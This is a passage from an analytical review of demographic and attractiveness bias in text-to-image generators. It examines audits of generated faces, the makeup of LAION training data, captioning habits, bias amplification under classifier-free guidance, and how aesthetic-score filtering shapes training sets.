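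This is a serious possibility for SCUT, because its training set contains no Black faces. *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that it consists of 4,000 Asian and 1,500 White people. MEBeauty includes Black people and still produces a similar result, so unequal responses are less likely to explain everything, though it has only about 2,550 photographs for six ethnic groups. The human ratings could test this more directly, since people rated generated and photographed faces of both groups. But for those ratings, Alvero and colleagues report only tests of whether each group gains, not whether White faces gain more.

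Differences between the photographs could also distort the comparison. If the photographs of White people were blurrier, more casual or taken at worse angles than those of Black people, generated White faces would seem to gain more. SCUT-FBP5500 has the opposite effect. Its photographs score well and include White people but no Black people, so they raise the average for real White faces and shrink the apparent gain for generated ones. Repeating the check within the Chicago database alone, where all the portraits follow one standard, would remove most of these problems.

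Alvero and colleagues adjusted the gaps among generated faces for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat, blur and 38 other features, such as make-up and beards. After these adjustments, 77% of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty, so blur and age in the generated faces are unlikely to explain the gap on these two main scores. The gap vanished on CelebA/SwinFace, but the same network supplied both the attractiveness score and the 38 features, so the adjustment may have removed the gap it was meant to test. The adjustments also don't correct for unequal responses.

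All the human raters lived in the United States, but the automatic scores reflect other tastes. People in China rated the SCUT photographs, and Hamel and Busch describe MEBeauty's raters as about 300 people from varied cultures. These groups are unlikely to share a purely American standard, so their agreement about the bottom of the ranking suggests that American taste alone doesn't explain it. However, none of the scores represents Nigerian or Ethiopian taste in particular, and a panel in Lagos might rank the faces differently.

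The audit also offers little evidence about older people. None of its prompts included an age, and nobody in SCUT-FBP5500 is over 60. It remains unknown whether generated 75-year-old women are more attractive than real women of that age.

### Beautiful, happy and clever

People tend to credit others they find attractive with other good qualities, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. In *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), participants found the same individuals more attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy when a beauty filter was applied to their photographs. AI models that interpret pictures make the same association. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), such models chose between opposite traits for original and beautified faces. When their answers for the two versions differed significantly, they nearly always assigned the good trait to the beautified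 face.

Image generators could reverse this association and make a person attractive because the prompt calls them clever. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tested this with 26,400 faces, half from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half from version 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for an Asian, Black or White man or woman, either with one trait from five pairs, such as "intelligent" and "unintelligent", or with no trait (the "neutral" faces). Each model generated 200 faces for every combination.

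The researchers did not ask anyone to rate these faces. They turned each one into a vector, using both CLIP and a face-recognition network called ArcFace, and used each model's own "attractive" and "unattractive" faces as reference points. For a trait $a$, such as "intelligent", their measure is

$$L_a=\overline{d}(a,\text{unattractive})-\overline{d}(a,\text{attractive}),$$

where $\overline{d}$ is the average distance between all pairs of faces from the two sets. A positive value means that the "intelligent" faces lie closer to the "attractive" ones.

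In both models, faces with good traits were closer to the "attractive" faces, and faces with bad traits were closer to the "unattractive" ones. This held for all six combinations of race and sex and for both kinds of vector, except for one result for sociable Asian men that was not significant. The "attractive" and "unattractive" faces seem to be sound reference points. Alvero and colleagues ran their three automatic scores on nearly all of them, and each score clearly separated the two sets.

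The link between traits and looks could still have simpler causes. All five negative words begin with "un-", and the models may respond to "unintelligent" and "unattractive" in similar ways partly because the words look alike. "Stupid", "dishonest" and "ugly" would make a better test. Smiles could matter, if the models draw both happy and attractive people smiling. Age could also matter, because the positive words generally produced younger faces.

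The neutral faces matter most for everyday use, since few users ask for "attractive" faces. In version 2.1, neutral faces tended to be closer to the "unattractive" ones. In version 3.5, women's neutral faces had moved towards the "attractive" ones in all three racial groups. White and Black men's neutral faces had also moved that way when measured with ArcFace, though much less than women's, but men's faces showed no such shift when measured with CLIP.

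Some of these shifts are tiny despite very low p-values. On a related measure based on correlations, the shift in CLIP vectors for Asian women was 0.003, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The statistical test treats all 40,000 pairs from two sets of 200 faces as separate observations, although each face appears in 200 pairs. The sizes of the shifts are therefore more informative than the p-values. White women had the largest shifts, at 0.021 with CLIP and 0.073 with ArcFace.

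The comparison between versions also lacks a fixed scale, because each model's faces are compared with reference faces from the same model. If version 3.5 made its "unattractive" women uglier, its neutral women would be relatively closer to the "attractive" ones without becoming any prettier. Alvero and colleagues' scores, which use a fixed scale, hardly differ between the same two models. The average gap over photographs was 0.94 standard deviations for version 2.1 and 0.98 for version 3.5 Medium. But those figures combine men and women, so a fall for men could hide a rise for women.

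FairFace classified both the men and the women from version 3.5 as younger than those from version 2.1. Looking through the pictures, the researchers also noticed that version 2.1 showed women both with and without make-up, whereas version 3.5 gave them a more uniform, polished look.

When prompted with the word "Asian", both versions produced only images of people who looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. The researchers saw nobody who looked South Asian, Southeast Asian, Central Asian or Middle Eastern. The study's results for Asian people are therefore only about East Asian-looking people.

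A woman's looks also affect whether software classifies her as a woman. The widely used tool DeepFace classified only 9.7% of version 3.5's "unhappy" women as women, and InsightFace only 12.3%. FairFace classified at least 88.7% of women correctly in every set with a negative trait, so most of the pictures probably did show women. An audit that counts women with DeepFace or InsightFace could miss many who look sad or plain, and so overstate how glamorous the generated women are.

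### When the prompt itself mentions looks

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* examined what happens when users do describe a person's appearance. The researchers built 1,496 short prompts, such as "a man with deep wrinkles", from lists of features and adjectives. They gave each prompt to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, both as written and after a language model had expanded it into a longer description. They then chose 1,200 of the 5,984 resulting images to be judged by 60 young women and non-binary people living in the UK, with three raters per image.

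The raters judged 86.5% of the people to have one of the three lightest Fitzpatrick skin types and 74% to be aged 18 to 34. They agreed well about skin tone (Krippendorff's alpha 0.77), fairly well about age (0.67), and much less about whether a face looked exaggeratedly ugly or seemed to have a beauty filter (both about 0.3). They placed 22% of the images in the more sexualised half of a six-point scale, although Freepik says it trained F-Lite only on images marked as safe.

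Many of the prompts specified traits that affect these percentages, so the percentages do not describe a default appearance. The word lists include blue, green and grey eyes, red and blonde hair, and six skin colours, three of which are "pale white", "fair" and "darker white". They also include "youthful", "elderly" and "ancient". A prompt for blue eyes will usually, and rightly, produce a light-skinned person. Other prompts specified dark skin or old age and pushed the totals the other way. A separate count for prompts that mention neither colour nor age would come closer to the default.

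Over the whole set, raters did not find that images matched unflattering prompts significantly worse than flattering ones, although the researchers had expected the models to do worse on unflattering prompts. Some examples did fit that expectation. All the women generated for "a woman with narrow lips" arguably had fuller lips than requested, and some of the men with "deep wrinkles" had no visible wrinkles. "A man with a hooked nose" produced one man with horns and none with a hooked nose. The models may have trouble with particular features, such as wrinkles and thin lips, rather than with everything that people consider ugly.

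## Do the training images explain the bias, or does the model add to it?

The usual explanation for these results is that old people and Nigerians are rare in the training images, so they are rare in the generated ones too. The training data clearly matter, since retraining SDXL on diverse portraits made its faces more varied. But a model trained on a fairly balanced set of images could still produce an unbalanced one, because of how people wrote the captions or how the model turns a prompt into a picture.

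### Whose pictures are on the web?

LAION-5B is one of the few large training sets that outsiders can inspect. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with about 50 billion images and discarded roughly 90% because CLIP scored the picture and its text as a poor match. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion had English captions and 2.26 billion had captions in more than 100 other languages. The rest had text in no identifiable language, such as product names. English captions outnumbered Chinese ones by about 16 to 1. Stability AI then trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on the English part, including a subset selected for high aesthetic scores.

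English captions come mostly from a few rich countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify countries from the place names in captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three web datasets. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions with a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). In LAION's Spanish captions, however, South America's share was 26.4%. Much of this skew therefore results from a developer's choice to train only on English captions.

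In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked at people rather than houses and flags. They ran detection software on an earlier LAION dataset and found about 200 million people large enough to classify. Among images that showed at least one person and had a country's name in the caption, the United States came first with 603,000 and India second with 602,000, although India has about four times the population. Counting by country name is rough, because Americans seldom write "United States" under pictures taken at home, and "China" in a caption may sometimes mean porcelain.

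Girrbach and colleagues' classifiers labelled 42% of the people men and 35% women, and could not determine the gender of most of the others. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports a similar shortage of women, who accounted for 35% of the images its researchers used to test Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues' race classifier labelled about 28% of all the people White, four times as many as Black, the next largest group. More than half had no visible sign of race that the classifier could use, so White people made up over half of those it did label.

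That skew is large, but smaller than in open models such as SANA and Kolors, whose default faces were more than 80% White. The classifier may also miss some people, because Girrbach and colleagues trained it on pictures whose captions contained words related to race or ethnicity. It could be better at recognising an Indian woman at a festival than one at a bus stop. On a sample of 648 images, it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

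The dataset has no age labels. Girrbach and colleagues summarise the nearest substitute, a 2019 audit by Dulhanty and Wong of ImageNet, an older collection of web photographs. People over 60 made up only 1.7% of the faces in its main training set, while males aged 15 to 29 made up 27%. ImageNet is an object-recognition dataset, so the audit is weak evidence about the images used to train generators.

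There is little systematic evidence on who takes the training images. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that web images from African countries often reflect Western rather than local perspectives. Taylor and colleagues found that 25 websites, mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, supplied about 36% of a 1.2-billion-image part of LAION-5B. Shops and agencies often photograph professional models, which would favour young and attractive faces, but Taylor and colleagues examined captions and web addresses rather than faces.

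Companies do not disclose the training sets of their current commercial generators, so outsiders cannot run these counts on them. Even Stability AI, which named LAION as the source for its early models, says only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained on "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. If the synthetic data include images from earlier generators, the model could learn those generators' defaults.

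### Women look younger online

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) provides the best evidence on age in online images. The researchers collected Google Images results for nearly 3,500 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker", and had people judge the age band of each face. On average, women looked about a third of an age band younger than men. The gap was slightly smaller when the search term included the sex, as in "female doctor", and about twice as large on Wikipedia.

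Make-up or the raters' own expectations could produce such a gap, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Part of this difference must come from the film industry, which may give fewer roles to older women.

The comparison with ordinary jobs is therefore better evidence. In U.S. census data, working women and men do not differ clearly in age. In production and service industries, the women were older in every census year examined, yet the men looked older in Google Images. Guilbeault and colleagues also report wider gaps for higher-status occupations, but the correlations are only 0.08 to 0.11, so status explains about 1% of the variation.

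If image generators learn from pictures like these, they should make women look somewhat younger than men, which several audits have found. But a gap of a few years between the sexes can't explain why 92% of the people in Wei and colleagues' test looked under 40. In the celebrity photographs, the most common age for men was 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images, so a generator that copied those pictures would produce many middle-aged men. Guilbeault and colleagues' result is therefore not enough to establish that skewed training data causes the youthful default, though it doesn't rule that out, because celebrities are a small and unusual part of the web and the study did not test image generators.

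The association between men and older age also appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI language model, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed similar patterns. If a product uses a language model to rewrite prompts, the rewriting could therefore specify that a woman is young before the image generator starts.

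### What captions leave out

People describing a picture usually leave out what they take for granted. In many English captions, a young white woman is just "a woman", while other women are "an old woman" or "an Asian woman". A model trained on these captions will associate "woman" mostly with young white women, even if its training images include many other women.

The marked phrases have a different problem, because photographers are more likely to write "old woman" when age is the point of the picture, such as in a study of wrinkled hands or an advertisement for a care home. They are likely to caption a photograph of a 70-year-old accountant with her name or job instead. The model would then learn what an old woman looks like from pictures about old age. In the same way, it could learn what "Nigerian woman" means from photographs taken to illustrate Nigeria.

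There is good evidence that people write captions this way about sex. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined LAION captions that named occupations. The caption included a word for the mechanic's sex in 68% of pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of pictures of male mechanics. Across 62 occupations, captions for pictures of women tended to mention their sex more often in occupations where women were rarer.

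The evidence on race is less direct. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions seldom contain words like "Caucasian" because whiteness is treated as the default. Girrbach and colleagues identified the topics most closely associated with each group in LAION-400M. The topics for White people included general ones such as pregnancy, flowers and men's health, while those for South Asians and Southeast Asians included regional religions and sports. "Aging" was among the topics for White men, which is consistent with Midjourney's tendency to show older people as male and disproportionately White. However, a captioning model generated the descriptions they analysed, so some of these associations could come from that model rather than from the web data.

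In the original web captions, Middle Eastern people appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and Black people about one and a half times as often.

There seems to be no similar count for age, but a made-up example shows how much the convention could matter. Suppose that 20% of the women in the training images are old, and that captioners write plain "woman" for 90% of the young women but only 30% of the old ones. Old women then make up

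$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.9}\approx 7.7\%$$

of the pictures captioned "woman". The prompt "a woman" would return old women less than half as often as they occur in the training images, although the model had learned its captions perfectly.

AI-written captions might reduce the problem, because developers can instruct a captioning model to describe everyone in the same detail. But the captions might also repeat it. Of two sample captions from Girrbach and colleagues, one describes "a woman" with long black hair and a dark blazer, and the other describes someone "wearing traditional Middle Eastern attire". Neither gives an age, and only the second mentions a region.

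### Does the model exaggerate its data?

If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women, but only 10% of the generated ones are, the model seems to have made the bias worse. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues measured it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by generating 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they compared the percentage of women among the generated people, $G$, with the percentage in a sample of LAION images whose captions contained the occupation, $T$. Their measure is

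$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|,$$

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. For engineers, it is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.6 points. This leaves out occupations in which the majority sex changed between training and generation.

But the engineer prompt doesn't specify sex, and many of the training captions do. Women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions specified sex, and only 10% in the rest. They also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, the same share as in the training images whose captions, like the prompt, didn't specify sex. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with training captions more like their prompts.

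| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) | Range across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.6 | 10.2 to 17.6 |
| No words for sex | 8.7 | 6.5 to 13.6 |
| Closest to the prompt in wording | 6.8 | 3.6 to 12.6 |
| Closest in wording, no words for sex | 4.4 | 1.1 to 8.7 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. Some of it had come from words with several meanings. In LAION captions, "president" could mean the head of a company or a basketball club, while the model usually drew a national leader.

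When the team used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points. That figure is low partly because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify the person's sex. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.1 points, which is still small. Stable Diffusion 1.4 seems to reproduce the bias in its data quite faithfully when prompts resemble its training captions.

This result explains the amplification, but users still see it. Someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women from a model whose training images of engineers had 25% women. For the same reason, a developer who balanced the images without changing the captions might still get unbalanced output.

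Some amplification also remained after the closest match, especially for the prompt "A portrait photo of". Other components may contribute. The CLIP text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers for Stable Diffusion, was trained on a dataset that OpenAI never released. Safety filters can also change who appears. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, captions for pictures of women made up 35% of the prompts but produced 52% of the images that Stable Diffusion's filter blocked, though it blocked only 36 images in all.

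Girrbach and colleagues later tested the link between data and model on a much larger scale. They generated 100 pictures for each of about 3,700 social categories with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. For the categories common enough in LAION-400M to measure, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in the dataset. A linear fit based on the dataset shares accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation between categories, and 57% to 71% for one of the CLIP models they tested.

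This is strong evidence that the data shape the bias, but it can't show whether the model exaggerates it. A straight line would perfectly predict the output even of a model that doubled every departure from an even split, turning 40% women into 30% and 60% into 70%. In an appendix, the researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion pushes the shares of women and men towards the extremes, and they note that for many categories with mostly women in the data, the model still produced mostly men. They did not exclude captions that specify a person's sex, so the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found could explain part of this.

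Both studies examined sex bias, and neither measured age. Girrbach and colleagues also examined race, but their results were inconclusive because too few captions linked the categories with people who were not White.

### How guidance strengthens a skew

Seshadri and colleagues did not vary the guidance setting, and guidance gives a model a way to exaggerate even what it has learned correctly. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in an unfinished image $x_t$. With classifier-free guidance, it makes one estimate using the prompt $c$ and another using an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

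$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

When the guidance strength $w$ is 1, the empty prompt cancels out and the model follows only the prompt. Developers set it higher, partly to get better-looking pictures. The default is 4 for FLUX.2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3.

In an idealised case, the generated pictures follow the rule

$$p_w(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w,$$

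where $p(x)$ is how common a picture is without any prompt and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits it. Suppose that two groups are equally common, and that the prompt fits pictures of one group twice as well. At strength 1, the better-fitting group gets 2 pictures for every 1 of the other, or 67% against 33%. At strength 3, the ratio is $2^3$ to 1, or 89% against 11%. At 7, the smaller group has less than 1% of the pictures.

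Caption habits alone can produce a difference in fit of about this size. In LAION, 70% of the images of male mechanics had captions with no word for the person's sex, compared with 32% of the images of female mechanics, so "a mechanic" fits a man about 2.2 times as well. In the made-up example of the old women, the same rule at strength 3 would cut their share from 7.7% to 0.9%.

Guidance could also narrow the variety within a group. If the model has learned that "Indian woman" fits a woman in a sari better than one in jeans, a high guidance setting will favour the sari. It could likewise favour the most wrinkled faces for "an old woman". This is a plausible cause of the stereotypes and sameness that auditors have found, but the available experiments on guidance measured sex and race, not clothes or wrinkles.

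Real samplers follow the rule only approximately, because the model applies the correction separately at every level of noise, and together these corrections do not produce exactly the distribution in the formula. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, therefore distinguished the target distribution from what a model actually generates, and measured what the model generates. They prompted three models for faces of people in 33 occupations at five guidance strengths, with 100 images per occupation and strength, and repeated this three times.

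When strength ranged from 1 to 5 on FLUX.2, the highest and lowest shares of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. If an occupation's true share were 10% at every strength, sampling noise alone would still produce a difference of about 7 points across five independent batches of 100 images. Noise of that size explains only part of the result. A similar measure for four racial groups varied by 20.2 points on Stable Diffusion 3.

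The effect was smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the team tested only at strengths of 2.5 and above. They say that most of the change happens at low strengths, and the idealised rule predicts this too. In the two-group example, the larger group gains 22 points between strengths 1 and 3 but only about 2 between 5 and 7.5, so an experiment that starts at 2.5 misses much of the effect.

In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also depended on the prompt. Lawyers looked masculine and librarians feminine across the range of guidance strengths, while scientists stayed close to balanced. The figures are CLIP's ratings of how masculine each image looked, so they don't measure the share of men. Still, a skew that hardly changes with guidance strength probably comes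 mainly from what the model has learned.

### Why guidance favours men

Guidance does not always favour whichever group is in the majority. What matters is how the prompt changes the mix compared with the empty prompt. Under the idealised rule, the odds of a woman at strength $w$ are

$$O_w=O_{\varnothing}\left(\frac{O_1}{O_{\varnothing}}\right)^{w},$$

where $O_{\varnothing}$ is the odds with an empty prompt and $O_1$ the odds with the real prompt at strength 1. Suppose that a model draws 61% women with no prompt and 55% women for "a journalist". The prompt has lowered the share of women, and guidance exaggerates this change. At strength 3, only 43% of the journalists would be women, so a small majority of women would become a majority of men.

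Kim and colleagues found signs of this in real models. They compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four prompts for each, and checked whether higher guidance increased the share of the sex that holds most of the jobs in each occupation in the United States.

| Model | Majority in the occupation | Prompts where that majority grew | Average growth in those cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
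| Stable Diffusion 3 | Men | 75.0% | 8.4 |
| | Women | 70.8% | 5.2 |
| FLUX.2 | Men | 96.2% | 18.2 |
| | Women | 39.6% | 13.1 |

On both models, guidance had no net effect on women's share of the images for an occupation only when that share was already a little over 60% at low strength. Below that point, guidance tended to reduce it. To test the cause, the researchers made the empty prompt more male. The balance point moved to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% on FLUX.2, and the difference in amplification between men and women shrank. Because they changed the empty prompt directly, this is better evidence of a cause than the correlations between datasets and models.

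Guidance could affect age in the same way. If an empty prompt produces more old people than "a person" does, guidance will make them even rarer. Anyone could test this on an open model by generating images from the same prompt at guidance strengths 1 and 4 and counting the people who look over 60. Auditors usually can't run this test on a closed commercial product because it doesn't let them set the guidance strength.

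## What does filtering images for aesthetic quality remove?

Many developers use an aesthetic score to help choose training images. If the scoring software gives low scores to old faces or amateur snapshots, the generator will be trained on fewer of them, even if they are common on the web. The best-documented scoring software is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which LAION released in 2022 to pick out the most appealing images in LAION-5B.

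### From picture to score

The predictor works from an image's CLIP vector $v$ rather than from the picture itself, and calculates a score

$$s=w\cdot v+b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting this formula to people's ratings of pictures. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the score as an estimate of how much people would say they like an image, from 1 to 10. The score doesn't account for a picture's purpose, so a passport photograph is scored on the same scale as a studio portrait.

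Whoever builds the dataset then chooses a minimum score. LAION scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published subsets with different minimums.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on the subset with a minimum aesthetic score of 5. According to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*, Midjourney fine-tuned its model on the same subset.

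### Filters in newer models

Nobody outside the companies knows whether today's commercial generators depend on this predictor. Some open projects still use a similar cut-off. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) kept only LAION-5B images with an aesthetic score above 5. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) required a score of at least 5 for images from the two largest sources in their open dataset. *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for making synthetic training images, includes LAION's predictor as an optional filter.

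Other developers have built their own scorers. *Z-Image* (2025) trained its scorer on labels from professional annotators, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) trained one on choices that people or models made between pairs of images. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used an AI model to rate composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression, and kept the top 70% of the images that had passed its other checks. *Mage-Flow* raised the minimum score from 4.5 in the first stage of training to 6.5 in the last. These scorers learned from different ratings, so they do not necessarily share the biases of LAION's predictor, but outsiders cannot audit the private ones.

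### Which captions pass

Taylor and colleagues examined the 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and tested whether words for groups of people were more or less common in the captions of images that scored at least 6.5. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{word and pass})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{pass})}.$$

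About 0.05% of the 1.2 billion images pass the 6.5 threshold. If a word appeared in 2 million captions and was unrelated to whether an image passes, about 1,000 of those images would be expected to pass. If 2,000 passed, the ratio of actual to expected images would be 2 and the PMI, using base-2 logarithms, would be 1. If 500 passed, the PMI would be −1.

Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" were the most strongly associated with passing the filter, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), and they appeared in 15,706 of the captions that passed. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared in those captions less often than chance would predict. "Gay" appeared in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims.

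Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a male gaze, meaning that the predictor favours pictures made to please men. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. When the researchers adjusted images from the generator SD-Turbo to raise their aesthetic score, a classifier flagged more of them as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and the increase was larger for women than for men. But part of Taylor and colleagues' result could come from where the images were published. Many of the high-scoring images came from sites where artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, and these sites may have more pictures of women. Comparing high- and low-scoring images from the same site would show how much the site matters.

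Some of the words also don't reliably show who is in the picture. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, so they appeared about 40% or 50% as often as chance would predict, depending on the base of the logarithm. But 9,617 of the captions that passed contained "white", and only 26 contained "Latino" or a variant. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) checked captions with "white" and "black", found that the words mostly described clothes, and left them out of its analysis. The score for "white" is therefore weak evidence about White people.

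The 6.5 threshold is also much stricter than the threshold of 5 used for Stable Diffusion, and a stricter threshold magnifies small differences in score. If scores follow a bell curve, which roughly fits the sizes of LAION's subsets, and pictures captioned "woman" score 0.2 standard deviations above average, their share of the images would about double above 6.5 but grow only about 1.3 times above 5. The audit therefore probably overstates what the filter did to the first Stable Diffusion's main training set. It is more relevant to developers who fine-tune on the 6.5 subset, as many researchers do.

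### Paintings and pots

Taylor and colleagues also scored about 330,000 images of art. Of the 249,351 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or higher. None of those came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Because so few images reached 6.5, the share that reached 6 gives a better comparison.

| Museum department | Images | Scored 6 or more | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
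|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0.11% | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0% | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes. The table supports a simpler explanation at least as well: the predictor gives high scores to flat pictures and low scores to photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition, yet it has the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median (4.72) as the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (4.71). Japanese woodblock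 prints, which are flat, account for 60 of the 177 top images, and 55 of those are by Hokusai and Hiroshige. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a bias toward two-dimensional art may be part of the reason. Comparing Persian miniatures with European paintings, and African masks with European busts, would separate the two explanations.

The other 81,444 images came from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Of the 214 Paris street scenes by Edouard Cortès, 208 passed 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and no abstract paintings. The researchers conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. But Impressionist paintings scored about as high as realist ones, so high scores may reflect recognisable scenes more than photorealism.

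### Whose ratings?

The ratings behind the predictor came from three small groups. About 60% of the rated images are photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site whose members voted on one another's entries between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts rated, and the 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which are images from LAION-5B chosen to teach the predictor about logos and lettering. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers and found that, of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

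Schuhmann made the final choices by eye, preferring the simple formula because he liked its rankings of LAION's images best, although some more complex models predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. The models he chose between had all learned from other people's ratings, and the contest photographs had about 210 ratings each, so Taylor and colleagues go too far in concluding that the predictor follows the taste of one white Western man. A better criticism is that he combined ratings that meant different things. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, and gave lower scores in contests about unpleasant themes such as fear. The AI enthusiasts rated each picture without a theme.

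### From taste in photographs to taste in faces

Western photographers might favour young, pale faces, and the predictor might have learned this from them. The direct evidence for either step is weak.

*The Beauty of Capturing Faces* (Redi, Rasiwasia and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,141 portraits from the same contest site. Software estimated each sitter's age, sex and race, and each of these had at most a very weak correlation with the portrait's rating. The sharpness of the eyes mattered much more. But contest themes could hide a preference for youth. Voters in a contest called "Portrait Of The Elderly", for example, were presumably comparing old people with each other. The choice of sitters was skewed towards youth in any case, as a third of them looked 14 to 26.

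*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested the predictor's response to skin tone more directly, by lightening and darkening the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. Both changes lowered the score, and the lightened versions scored only about 0.03 points higher than the darkened ones. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount, so the predictor was probably reacting to the editing rather than to skin colour. On faces generated by SDXL, it had seemed to favour darker skin, and by a much larger margin. An audit that used only generated faces would therefore have reported a bias that hardly exists for photographs.

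Xu's test changed the brightness of people's skin but not their hair, features or age, so it left out most of what distinguishes one group's faces from another's. It also did not compare scores between unedited photographs of different people. Mannering and colleagues found no clear pattern in which facial features raised this predictor's score, though they did find one for models trained on human preferences.

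In the caption audit, images whose captions mentioned Asian or African people passed more often than those whose captions mentioned Europeans or "Caucasians", so the audit doesn't show a preference for European faces either. The difference may be because captions seldom mention that someone is white, and "Asian" can also describe a temple or a meal. The scores for artworks don't help, because a low score for a photograph of a Yoruba mask isn't evidence of how the filter would score a photograph of a Yoruba woman.

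Filtering could still remove more pictures of some groups even if the predictor's scores did not depend on the faces in them. In Xu's test, blurring a photograph lowered its score about six times as much as changing the skin tone did. If pictures of old people, or of people in poorer countries, are more often snapshots taken with cheap cameras, a filter that penalises blur will discard more of them. Nobody seems to have measured this. A study could compare scores for people of different ages and origins, first in portraits taken by one studio under the same lights and then in ordinary web photographs. Any gap that appeared only in the web photographs would come from how people were photographed.

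### Filtering by image-text similarity

There is better evidence about age for a different filter. Before LAION scored images for aesthetic quality, it used CLIP to check whether each image matched its text. CLIP turns both the image and the text into vectors, and LAION kept an English pair only if the cosine similarity between the two vectors was at least 0.28. Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising LAION's thresholds by just 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16% of LAION-5B.

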